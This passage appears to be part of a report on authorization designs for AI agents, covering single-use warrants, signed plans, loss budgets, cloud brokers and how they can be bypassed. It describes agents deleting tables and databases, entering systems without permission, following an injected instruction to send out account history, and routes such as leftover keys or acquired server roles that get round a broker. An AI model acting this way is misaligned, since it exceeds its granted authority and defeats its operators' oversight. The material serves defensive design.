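The main practical objection to single-use warrants is that a long task could require too many approvals. A finance manager can confirm a handful of payments on her phone each day, but an agent may take thousands of steps in a night. If a thousand of those steps needed her approval and each approval took ten seconds, she would spend almost three hours on them and would probably stop reading long before the end.

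### How well people check permission prompts

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

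A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. Anthropic acknowledges that most approval prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and if 97% of them were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, which draws on Anthropic's data, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that judges each command automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did as well late in a session as at the start.

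The decline during a session fits fatigue, but even fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Many testers may not have recognized the danger from the command's text, just as an approver at PocketOS might not have recognized the production volume from its identifier. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it built the classifier and made it the default for individual and team subscribers. The classifier also missed 116 commands.

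When Claude Code presents a plan of what it intends to do, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through the prompts. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one only because they prefer another approach. Still, the difference is a reason to ask people about a whole plan instead of every step in it.

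### Warrants issued by rules

A policy service can issue warrants for routine payments automatically and send only the exceptions to the manager. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), a system from Virginia Tech, issues a short-lived token for each tool call in a median of 67 microseconds, so automatic issuing adds almost no delay.

Any judgment then has to be written into the rules. A tired manager might miss one forged invoice and catch the next, but a service that never compares account numbers will approve all of them, at any hour and as fast as the agent can submit them.

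An advantage of rules is that people can examine them before anything happens. Suresh and Gao wrote a program that searches a policy for contradictions and dangerous combinations. In their customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded.

Small error rates also matter more over a long task. Suppose an automatic issuer wrongly approves one harmful action in every thousand requests, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one harmful approval in a thousand requests is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

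### A signed plan with five actions

Schrock, who wrote the Action Evidence Boundary draft, also proposed a way to approve a whole plan at once in *Bounded Execution Programs for Consequential Agent Actions* (2026). A person or service signs a graph of permitted actions, and software admits each action only when the graph allows it. The graph cannot contain loops, so no action can wait for itself.

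Suppose the accounts agent has to pay the 4,200-euro invoice from an account that holds too little money. The finance manager signs this plan at noon, and it expires at one o'clock:

| Action | When it may start |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask a credit agency about the supplier | Immediately |
| 2. Move 4,200 euros from the reserve account | After action 1 has succeeded |
| 3. Pay the supplier 4,200 euros | After action 2 has succeeded |
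| 4. Try the payment a second time | After action 3 has provably failed |
| 5. Send the supplier a payment notice | After action 3 has succeeded |

Each action may happen only once. The plan allows four attempts in total, because no route through it needs more, and only one action may be in progress at a time. The signature covers all of these rules, so removing a condition or raising a limit would invalidate it.

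As with Tenuo warrants, a signed file cannot count its own uses. Schrock therefore requires a shared store that keeps the state of the plan. When the agent wants to pay the supplier, the store works as follows:

1. The agent requests a place for action 3 under a new identifier.
2. The store checks that the plan is active, the payment matches the one in the plan, action 2 has succeeded, and action 3 still has a place left.
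3. It checks every budget with the formula reserved + consumed + amount ≤ limit, and then reserves the place and the attempt.
4. Just before the payment goes out, the store checks again that nobody has suspended or revoked the plan. It marks the place and the attempt as used, and only then releases the payment.
5. The store records whether the payment succeeded, provably failed or has an unknown outcome.

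The agent can take all five actions without a new decision from the manager, but each action still uses up its own single-use right. If the agent requests the payment again under the old identifier, the store rejects the request because it never accepts an identifier twice. The store rejects a request under a new identifier too, because the plan has no remaining use of action 3. It also does not apply the manager's approval to a separate payment outside the plan.

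If the connection drops after the agent sends the payment, neither action 4 nor action 5 can start, because each needs a definite payment outcome. The unresolved payment also occupies the single slot for actions in progress. Once the bank confirms that no money moved, the agent can make the second attempt.

A budget in euros would be less intuitive in this plan, because Schrock's design never returns a charge once an action has started, even if the action provably fails. The first attempt would use up a budget of 4,200 euros and block the second, so the manager would have to set the budget at 8,400 euros. The condition on action 4 would then prevent a double payment.

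### What the graph leaves open

The conditions in the graph depend only on whether an action happened, so action 1 succeeds even if the agency reports that the supplier is bankrupt. To make the payment depend on the agency's answer, the company must require a favorable report in the evidence rules for action 3. The plan also lacks a notice for a successful second attempt. An action with several predecessors must wait for all of them, so the company would need to add a sixth action after action 4 to send it.

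Few people could foresee every branch of a long task. Schrock therefore lets an entry in the graph describe a type of action, such as any payment below 5,000 euros to an approved supplier, and a plan may allow up to a million occurrences of it. Each payment would still use up one occurrence, but a plan that allows a thousand of them comes close to a standing permission with an expiry time and a counter.

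The protection depends on how narrowly someone writes the plan and how carefully the signer reads it. Schrock notes that a signature does not show that the signer understood the objective or chose suitable limits. A graph may have up to 256 entries, and a manager might read one that long no more closely than a permission prompt.

### Replacing a plan halfway through

Nobody can edit a signed plan. If the agent discovers a delivery charge of 100 euros, it needs a new version with a payment of 4,300 euros. The same signer must sign the new version, with a fresh approval and the digest of the old one. The store rejects the replacement while any place in the old plan is reserved. After the switch, no new action can start under the old plan, but the store can still record the outcomes of actions already under way.

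Because the new version starts with empty counters, the supplier may be paid twice if the outcome of the first payment is unknown and the new plan contains an unconditional payment. The plan's author can require evidence about earlier actions, but may forget to. A plan with a limit of 10,000 euros would also allow up to 30,000 euros in total after two replacements. A company therefore needs a separate limit that applies across all versions.

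EMILIA Protocol has published an open-source implementation that can keep the plan's state in memory or in a PostgreSQL database, along with test cases and a limited analysis of the possible states. Schrock says these materials are not evidence of an independent implementation or of lasting use in production. The draft includes no results from attacks or speed measurements.

### Payments that are acceptable one at a time

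Suppose the policy service approves any payment below 5,000 euros to an approved supplier. A fraudster who controls one such supplier submits 40 invoices for 4,900 euros each, and the agent passes them on. Each payment satisfies the rule and has its own warrant, so the company loses 196,000 euros.

A daily limit of 50,000 euros would stop the eleventh payment, but the company would still lose 49,000 euros, and honest suppliers would have to wait until the next day to be paid. A lower limit would reduce the loss but interrupt ordinary work more often.

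AgentCap's budgets limit the number of calls instead of the amount of money spent. In Suresh and Gao's sample policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent can get the token only if it has already obtained permission to check the account balance and the recipient appears in a trusted source, such as the user's instructions.

The conditions for issuing a new token do not depend on how many tokens the agent has already used. An agent can make a payment, ask for another token and pay again, so a budget of one call per token does not limit the number of payments in a task. The sample policy also protects the payment's recipient but not its amount. When one agent delegates to another, the child's budget cannot exceed the parent's, but the published rule does not limit the combined budget of several children.

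Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

| | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without AgentCap | 45.6% | 33.2% | 23.2% | 12.0% |
| Successful attacks with AgentCap | 5.1% | 0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Drop in harmless tasks completed, in percentage points | 3.1 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 5.9 |

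They ran each test once, so the figures don't include an estimate of random variation. They also wrote the policies themselves from descriptions of the tools and tasks, though they finalized them before the test. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o did so because the policy didn't protect the value the attacker changed or didn't mark its source as untrusted.

The improvement comes from the whole set of rules, and the call budget probably contributed little. In a separate scenario, AgentCap completed the work and blocked all three malicious calls. A system with only time limits and call budgets let eight calls through before the budget ran out, because a counter cannot distinguish the user's calls from an attacker's.

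### Ten coupons and one refund

Some calls can cause much larger losses than others, so *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows from insurance and sets a budget for possible losses. Each action's reserve, or toll, is a cautious estimate of how much more it could cost than a safe alternative, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve.

If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software sets it aside and issues a token for the exact action. The token contains a maximum toll, an expiry time and a digest of the facts behind the estimate. If those facts change or the toll would now be higher, the agent can no longer use the token. The budget falls by the full reserve even if no loss follows.

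The weak point was small payments, which Chen's first version treated as approved in advance. A refund of 500 dollars needed a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 blocked it. An agent could instead issue ten coupons of 50 dollars each, with no reserve at all, and give away the same 500 dollars. Chen's revised version adds up the payments to each customer over a period and computes the reserve from the total E:

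Φ(E) = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0).

| Request, with a budget of 500 | Reserve | Amount released |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of 500 dollars | 675 | None |
| Ten coupons, each assessed alone | 0 | 500 dollars |
| Ten coupons, assessed on a running total | 450 after seven coupons, 525 with the eighth | 350 dollars |
| Ten coupons, assessed together beforehand | 675 | None |

A running total alone stops the eighth coupon only after seven have gone out. Chen also assesses a divided payment as a whole before releasing any part of it. To do this, the software must be able to link the coupons, which may be impossible if the agent requests them one at a time. Each customer also has a separate total, so a fraudster with ten accounts could collect one coupon on each without any reserve. Only a further limit for the whole shop would catch this.

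Chen also derives a guarantee for the whole task. If the probability that the loss from each action s exceeds its reserve is at most α_s, and these probabilities add up to at most α, then total losses stay within total reserves throughout the task with a probability of at least 1 − α. If an α of 5% is divided equally among a thousand actions, each action's loss can exceed its reserve in at most one case in 20,000. Few companies have enough data about their agents' losses to estimate the probability of such rare events.

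In a live test, three models worked on two database tasks, one of which tempted them to delete a table that only appeared to be unused. With a budget of 500, the system prevented the full loss in all 30 runs. With a budget of 6,500, enough to cover the deletion, each GPT model deleted the table in all five runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. A loss budget therefore protects against a harmful action only if the action's estimated loss exceeds the remaining budget. The losses and reserves come from Chen's own model, and the coupon tests used prepared cases with an in-memory ledger.

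### Standing permission for low-stakes work

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose giving agents standing permissions for low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, based on facts such as membership of an organization, a safety certificate or a good reputation. In fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only when it needed it and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate.

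This division makes sense for an accounts agent that mostly reads invoices and drafts messages, and EU payment law makes a similar exception for small purchases. Chen's coupons show its weakness, since each one is minor but together they do damage. Standing permission for minor actions therefore also needs a total limit. Tomašev and colleagues propose caps on the value of transactions only for agents that are trusted little, while those with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. They acknowledge that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only easy tasks.

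### Access that stays open and access for one task

Under continuous authorization, an agent's access stays open, but the system reassesses it whenever relevant facts change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested and approved for normal market conditions. If the market becomes much more volatile, the evidence from those tests no longer applies, and the system can reduce the agent's trading limit or require human approval. The system can restore the wider authority when new evidence supports doing so.

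The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. In Shajari's example, an order is authorized under version 41 and waits in a queue. Before it goes out, new evidence lowers the trading limit, which creates version 42. The gateway then rejects the order because version 41 is out of date, even though nobody has edited a policy or withdrawn an approval.

Like other repeated policy checks, this would not stop a duplicate order, so each order would still need a single-use right. Shajari, an independent researcher, tested the design only with prepared scenarios in a simulated trading system.

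Cloudflare, a network and security company, proposes limiting an agent's access to one task. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock describes an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary. The agent receives a ten-minute credential for those operations, and the surrounding software checks every action. A person approves the task's template once, not each run. Silverlock reserves further approvals for exceptional decisions and compares constant prompts to those of Windows User Account Control, which people learned to dismiss.

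The agent's access can shrink during the task but never grow. When the agent collects the processor's report, the software closes the connection to the processor's support desk before showing the agent the contents. One of the ledgers contains a hidden instruction to send the full account history to that desk, and when the agent tries to obey, the software blocks it.

This design does not make actions single-use by default. A company could come close to single-use permission by defining a payment as an event that revokes the agent's permission to pay, but two simultaneous payments might both go through before the change took effect. Silverlock describes an architecture and gives no measurements. Cloudflare sells the type of network controls that the architecture relies on.

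### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far mainly asked questions. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, seeks opinions on how companies use agents, what risks worry them and which new protocols they support. The answers will shape a demonstration project. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST plans to draw on its existing guidelines for digital identity, for protecting tokens from theft and misuse, and for zero-trust architecture, in which a system does not trust a request merely because of where it comes from. NIST also asks whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a temporary one for each task.

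The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on NIST's next steps. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* argues that agents need a strong identity foundation.

More specific guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies recommends a distinct identity for every agent, with strong authentication, tightly scoped privileges and continuous verification, according to Enterprise Security Tech. These recommendations would rule out the broad token used to delete PocketOS's database, but they do not require single-use authority, as EU law does for many online payments. A company could follow them with a token that can be reused freely for ten minutes, as long as it keeps checking the agent and limits the token to the task.

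## Cloud brokers that hold the credentials for an agent

Cloud providers' software checks credentials such as this ten-minute token, but it would not recognize a single-use warrant. A company that rents servers from a provider cannot change this software, just as PocketOS could not change Railway's. But it can put a broker between the agent and the provider. The broker checks a warrant for each change and then makes the change.

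Agents in the cloud typically run under long-lived service accounts with broad permissions, according to He and Yu's *OpenKedge* (2026). He and Yu, who work at OpenKedge.io, have since designed two connected systems to replace such accounts. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes an issuer, SAB, that signs a certificate for each proposed change it approves. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker, SEB, that checks the certificate and carries out the change. Both papers are preprints from June 2026.

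### A certificate for one firewall rule

Suppose a web service is responding slowly, and an operations agent wants to open port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic, to machines in the company's own network. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), this means adding a rule to a security group, the firewall around a set of servers. The agent has no credential for this, so it submits the change to SAB, which works as follows:

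1. SAB turns the proposal into a contract that specifies the security group, the port, the permitted addresses and a way to undo the change.
2. It collects evidence, such as the incident ticket, the measured delays and the current firewall settings, and computes a digest of it.
3. It scores the possible consequences.
4. It obtains the approvals that the score requires.
5. It signs a certificate that contains the contract, the evidence digest, the policy version and an expiry time.

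The score is a weighted sum,

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU.

B measures how much of the system the change affects, P the privileges it adds, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of undoing it and U the uncertainty of the evidence. Engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents. He and Yu give the firewall rule a score of 8.5, which puts it on level 4 of a scale from 0 (advice only) to 5 (never allowed). At level 4, several independent validation programs must approve the change and human operators must sign it. Their signatures cover the contract and the evidence, so nobody can reuse them for another change. If the agent had asked to open port 22, which is used for remote logins, to the whole internet, a security validator would have vetoed the request.

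The certificate as first described had no serial number, so a broker could have accepted it again before it expired, unless the first change had altered the facts the certificate depended on. In the design for SEB, He and Yu add a number that the broker accepts only once, which makes the certificate a single-use warrant.

### From the certificate to an AWS credential

The agent presents the certificate to SEB with its request. SEB checks the signature, the expiry time and the policy version, and compares the request with the contract. It also checks the revocation epoch, a counter that the company raises to cancel all outstanding certificates. SEB then reads the current firewall settings from AWS and refuses the request if they differ too much from the evidence. Finally, it reserves the certificate's number in a database that cannot store the same number twice.

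SEB requests a temporary credential from AWS only at this point, and the credential is limited to adding inbound rules to this security group. AWS's permission system may not be able to restrict the port or the addresses, so SEB sends the change request through its own proxy, which compares these details with the contract just before forwarding it. If neither AWS nor the proxy can enforce a limit in the contract, SEB refuses the change.

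The certificate works only once, but the AWS credential works repeatedly for at least 15 minutes. A thief who obtained the credential and could reach AWS without the proxy might open other ports in the same security group. The design by He and Yu relies on the credential's narrow scope and on the proxy to contain this risk. Their prototype requests 60-second credentials for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers.

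If SEB crashes around the time it contacts AWS, the crash can leave it unclear whether the change happened, as when the payment service lost its connection to the bank. SEB sends an idempotency key where the provider supports one, and after restarting it checks with the provider whether the change happened. If the provider offers no reliable way to check, SEB treats the certificate as used and the agent needs a new one.

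### Speed and fault tests

He and Yu measured the prototype against live AWS and Kubernetes services, with 5,000 trials for each setup. They reported median times and estimated the totals by adding SEB's time to the time for a direct change.

| | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change without SEB | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Time SEB adds | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Part spent reading the current state | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
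| Part spent obtaining the credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
| Estimated total | 40.7 ms | 221.9 ms |
| Most requests per second | 820 | 240 |

The paper's conclusion says AWS adds 195 milliseconds. This would fit the 105.2 milliseconds that the text gives once for obtaining the credential, but the table gives a different figure. The added time on AWS is therefore uncertain, though either figure is negligible for a firewall change. Neither includes the time a person needs to approve or the time SAB takes to decide, which was a median of 185 milliseconds for the validators in a separate test.

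A cancelled certificate kept working for up to 5.2 seconds, because SEB refreshes its copy of the revocation epoch every five seconds. If SEB loses contact with the revocation service, it refuses all changes once that copy is five seconds old. The strictest drift setting rejected a request after any change to the security group, even to its description, which blocked 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload.

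The researchers also sent SEB 1,000 requests for each of nine kinds of fault, including reused certificates, altered parameters and outdated policies. SEB refused them all. In 50 simulated crashes, it made no duplicate changes. However, every faulty request in these tests went to SEB or its proxy. He and Yu list an agent calling AWS directly as a threat, but they report no test in which an agent tried this with another credential.

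SEB also cannot correct a bad decision by the issuer. If the issuer admitted an unsafe change, SEB would carry it out because its certificate would be valid. He and Yu tested SAB on one workstation with simulated cloud services and found an unsafe admission rate of 0.4%. In the same test, SAB reduced human approvals by 68% compared with sending every proposal to a person.

### Authority derived from one decision

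Access systems usually attach permissions to a lasting role, such as "operations agent", and check whether the role covers a request. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) instead propose an "execution identity", which is temporary authority that a broker derives from one recorded decision. The agent's name appears in the record but gives the agent no right to act.

The record, called a justification proof, contains the proposed change, the relevant facts, the policy, the risk and a boundary B. The boundary limits the action, the resources, the time and any conditions that must hold just before the change. Several evaluators vote on this record. If they approve it, the broker creates an execution identity EI whose scope must satisfy

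Scope(EI) ≼ B,

meaning that it may be narrower than the approved boundary but never wider. For the deletion of one server, the boundary might name that server, last five minutes and require a final check that the server is receiving no traffic.

In a test with 10,000 artificial changes, a standing role could alter an average of 450 resources, while an execution identity could alter one. The researchers then kept the decision process but let the broker use standing credentials again. All 300 attempts to depart from the approved action, resource or time succeeded, compared with none before, so carefully recording what someone approved does little if the broker's credential permits much more.

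An execution identity is not automatically single-use, because its boundary does not limit the number of uses. The 300 attempts tested actions outside the boundary, but not repeats of the approved action within it. Repeating a deletion may be harmless, but ordering a new server twice would cost money. To make the identity single-use, the broker would also have to record each use, as SEB does with its certificate numbers.

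### Where standing permission remains

The drop from 450 resources to one applies only to what a single approval allows. The broker can still obtain credentials for all 450 because it must be able to carry out whatever change someone approves next, so standing permission has moved from the agent to the systems around it.

| Where it remains | What someone in control of it could do |
|---|---|
| The broker's own role | Obtain credentials and make changes without a certificate |
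| The issuer's signing key | Sign certificates for changes nobody reviewed |
| The broker's update channel | Install a version that skips the checks |
| Cloud administrator accounts | Remove the rules that reserve changes for the broker |
| Recovery accounts | Make changes while the broker is out of service |

A company could limit some of these powers, for instance by giving each part of its business a separate broker. Recovery accounts are harder to avoid because an SEB outage blocks every change by an agent. He and Yu provide an emergency route in which a human operator signs an override and SEB checks the signature. That route fails if SEB is down, so at least one account probably has to work without SEB. He and Yu warn that emergency access outside SAB leaves no evidence of why someone acted, and they prefer narrow, short-lived certificates even in a crisis.

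Moving the permission from the agent to a broker is still worthwhile. An operations agent reads tickets, logs and web pages, and may follow an instruction injected into any of them. The broker applies fixed rules to a structured request, so persuasive text has no effect on its checks. One broker is also easier to guard than a hundred agents, although an attacker who takes over the broker gains far more than one who takes over an agent.

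### The smallest groups that can open the port

Wu and colleagues offer a way to determine who still has the power to act. They look for every group of parties that can cause an action without a necessary decision by anyone outside the group. A group is minimal if no smaller part of it could do the same. In simplified notation,

minimal groups = min⊆ {Req(w) : w is a feasible route to the action}.

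Req(w) is the set of parties whose cooperation route w needs, and min⊆ removes from the list every set that contains a smaller set in the list. Routes through updates, password recovery and emergency access count as well as the ordinary route.

Suppose only the agent can propose the firewall rule, only the issuer can certify it, and the broker acts only on a valid certificate. The issuer here includes the people who approve the change.

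| Feasible routes | Minimal groups |
|---|---|
| The certificate route only | {agent, issuer, broker} |
| The certificate route, and an administrator can edit the firewall | {agent, issuer, broker} and {administrator} |
| Both of these, and the broker's operators can use its role without a certificate | {broker} and {administrator} |

Without the administrator's route, nobody can open the port alone. Adding that route leaves the agent as restricted as before, but lets one person open the port without a certificate. The last row omits the group of three because that group includes the broker, which can act alone. The three can still use the certificate route, but the change no longer requires them to cooperate.

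Wu and colleagues examine a similar case, a device that produces digital signatures. Normally, one party must issue a command and another must accept it, but an administrator who can install maintenance firmware can sign alone.

The company could require two administrators for each direct change, which would replace the minimal group {administrator} with {first administrator, second administrator}. But if one help-desk employee can reset both administrators' passwords, that employee alone is a minimal group. Wu and colleagues therefore count accounts and machines under common control as one party, no matter how many approvals they supply.

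The method does not find routes that the analyst has overlooked. A group of one is not necessarily a mistake, since a company may want an administrator to be able to restore service alone at night. But the company should then describe its protection as a limit on the agent, and not claim that every change needs a certificate.

### Routes that do not ask for a warrant

AWS adds a firewall rule when it receives a valid request with a sufficient credential, without checking with SAB whether anyone approved the rule. Only SEB requires a certificate, so a request that bypasses SEB does not need one. If an old key with firewall permissions is still in a configuration file, an agent can use it to open the port even after SEB has refused.

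Complete mediation requires every route to the firewall to pass through the check. He and Yu prove that an agent cannot change the infrastructure without a valid certificate, but they assume that the agent has no other credentials and that AWS rejects every identity outside the broker's path. Their earlier design in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) depends on the same kind of assumption. If an old key still worked, the proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to this company.

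The company therefore has to configure the cloud platform as well as install the broker. On AWS, organization-wide rules can deny high-risk changes unless they come from the broker's role or from a session labelled with a certificate's number. On Kubernetes, agents' accounts can have permission to read and propose but not to change anything. Before accepting a change, the cluster can also call a program that rejects it unless it has a certificate number that SEB has reserved. He and Yu acknowledge that converting older systems is complicated because the company has to cover every route.

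A log of correct refusals does not show that this worked, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a single run can include both a refusal at the boundary and a success by another route. The company could find such cases by comparing AWS's own history of firewall changes with SEB's records and investigating every change that SEB did not make, though this would reveal a bypass only after the port was open.

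Several times in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems they had no permission to use. A company's broker does not protect an outside system that does not require the broker's certificates.

### Resources an agent acquires during a task

An agent can also create a new route to a credential while following the rules. Suppose SAB approves one extra server for the slow web service, and the broker orders exactly that server. The server comes with a role that can edit other firewalls. If the agent can run programs on the server, it can use that role's credential, which did not exist when SAB made its decision. The organization-wide rules may still block the agent, but only from making the kinds of changes they cover.

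Cloud platforms already deal with part of this problem. AWS requires one permission to launch a server and another to attach a role to it, and Google Cloud has a similar requirement. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) want a general rule that covers servers, accounts, credentials, services and other agents. Both authors are affiliated with the company Accentrust and with US universities.

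In one of their examples, an agent may spend 20 dollars on a server that can only read data. The order, the price and the delivery receipt are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Checking the payment cannot reveal this, because a harmless server could have exactly the same payment record. Zhu and Wang therefore separate delivery from permission to use what arrived:

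1. The agent proposes the acquisition, and the system reserves any money it needs.
2. A broker places the order and puts whatever arrives in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it.
3. A program called a resolver reads the provider's records to determine what the new resource can do.
4. The system checks these powers against the task's limits, together with everything else the agent has acquired.
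5. If the check succeeds, the agent receives a handle that works only through the broker, never the actual credential.

The handle lets the agent refer to the server throughout the task, but it does not authorize any particular action. Each time the agent wants to use the server for a protected action, it needs a single-use effect permit for that action. The permit works like a warrant, and the broker checks it again and consumes it when the action takes effect.

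Checking all the acquired resources together catches problems that a spending limit would miss. An agent might hold one credential for reading sensitive data and another for publishing to the internet, each acceptable alone but dangerous together. It might also register four free helper programs under four names when the task allows one. A spending limit doesn't restrict free programs, but the system traces all four names to the same controller and counts them together. A refund does not reset this count if the purchased credential still works.

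Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 60 prepared cases covering five kinds of resource. The rules accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases, they connected the system to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized request to start a container. The software followed its rules in these tests, but the cases were small, local and fixed in advance, so they don't show how it would perform with a commercial cloud provider or against an agent looking for gaps.

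The design depends heavily on the resolver, because if a provider's records omit a power that comes with the server, the system may approve something more dangerous than it appears. When information is missing, Zhu and Wang therefore require the resolver to assume the widest possible powers or reject the resource. If a provider insists on giving the credential directly to the agent, a gateway has to block the agent from using it until the check is complete. Without such a gateway, the system cannot approve the resource.

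The proofs also assume that every acquisition goes through the broker. If the agent can open a web page and register for a free account, it receives a working password without quarantine. The company then has to restrict the agent's web access as well as its cloud access.
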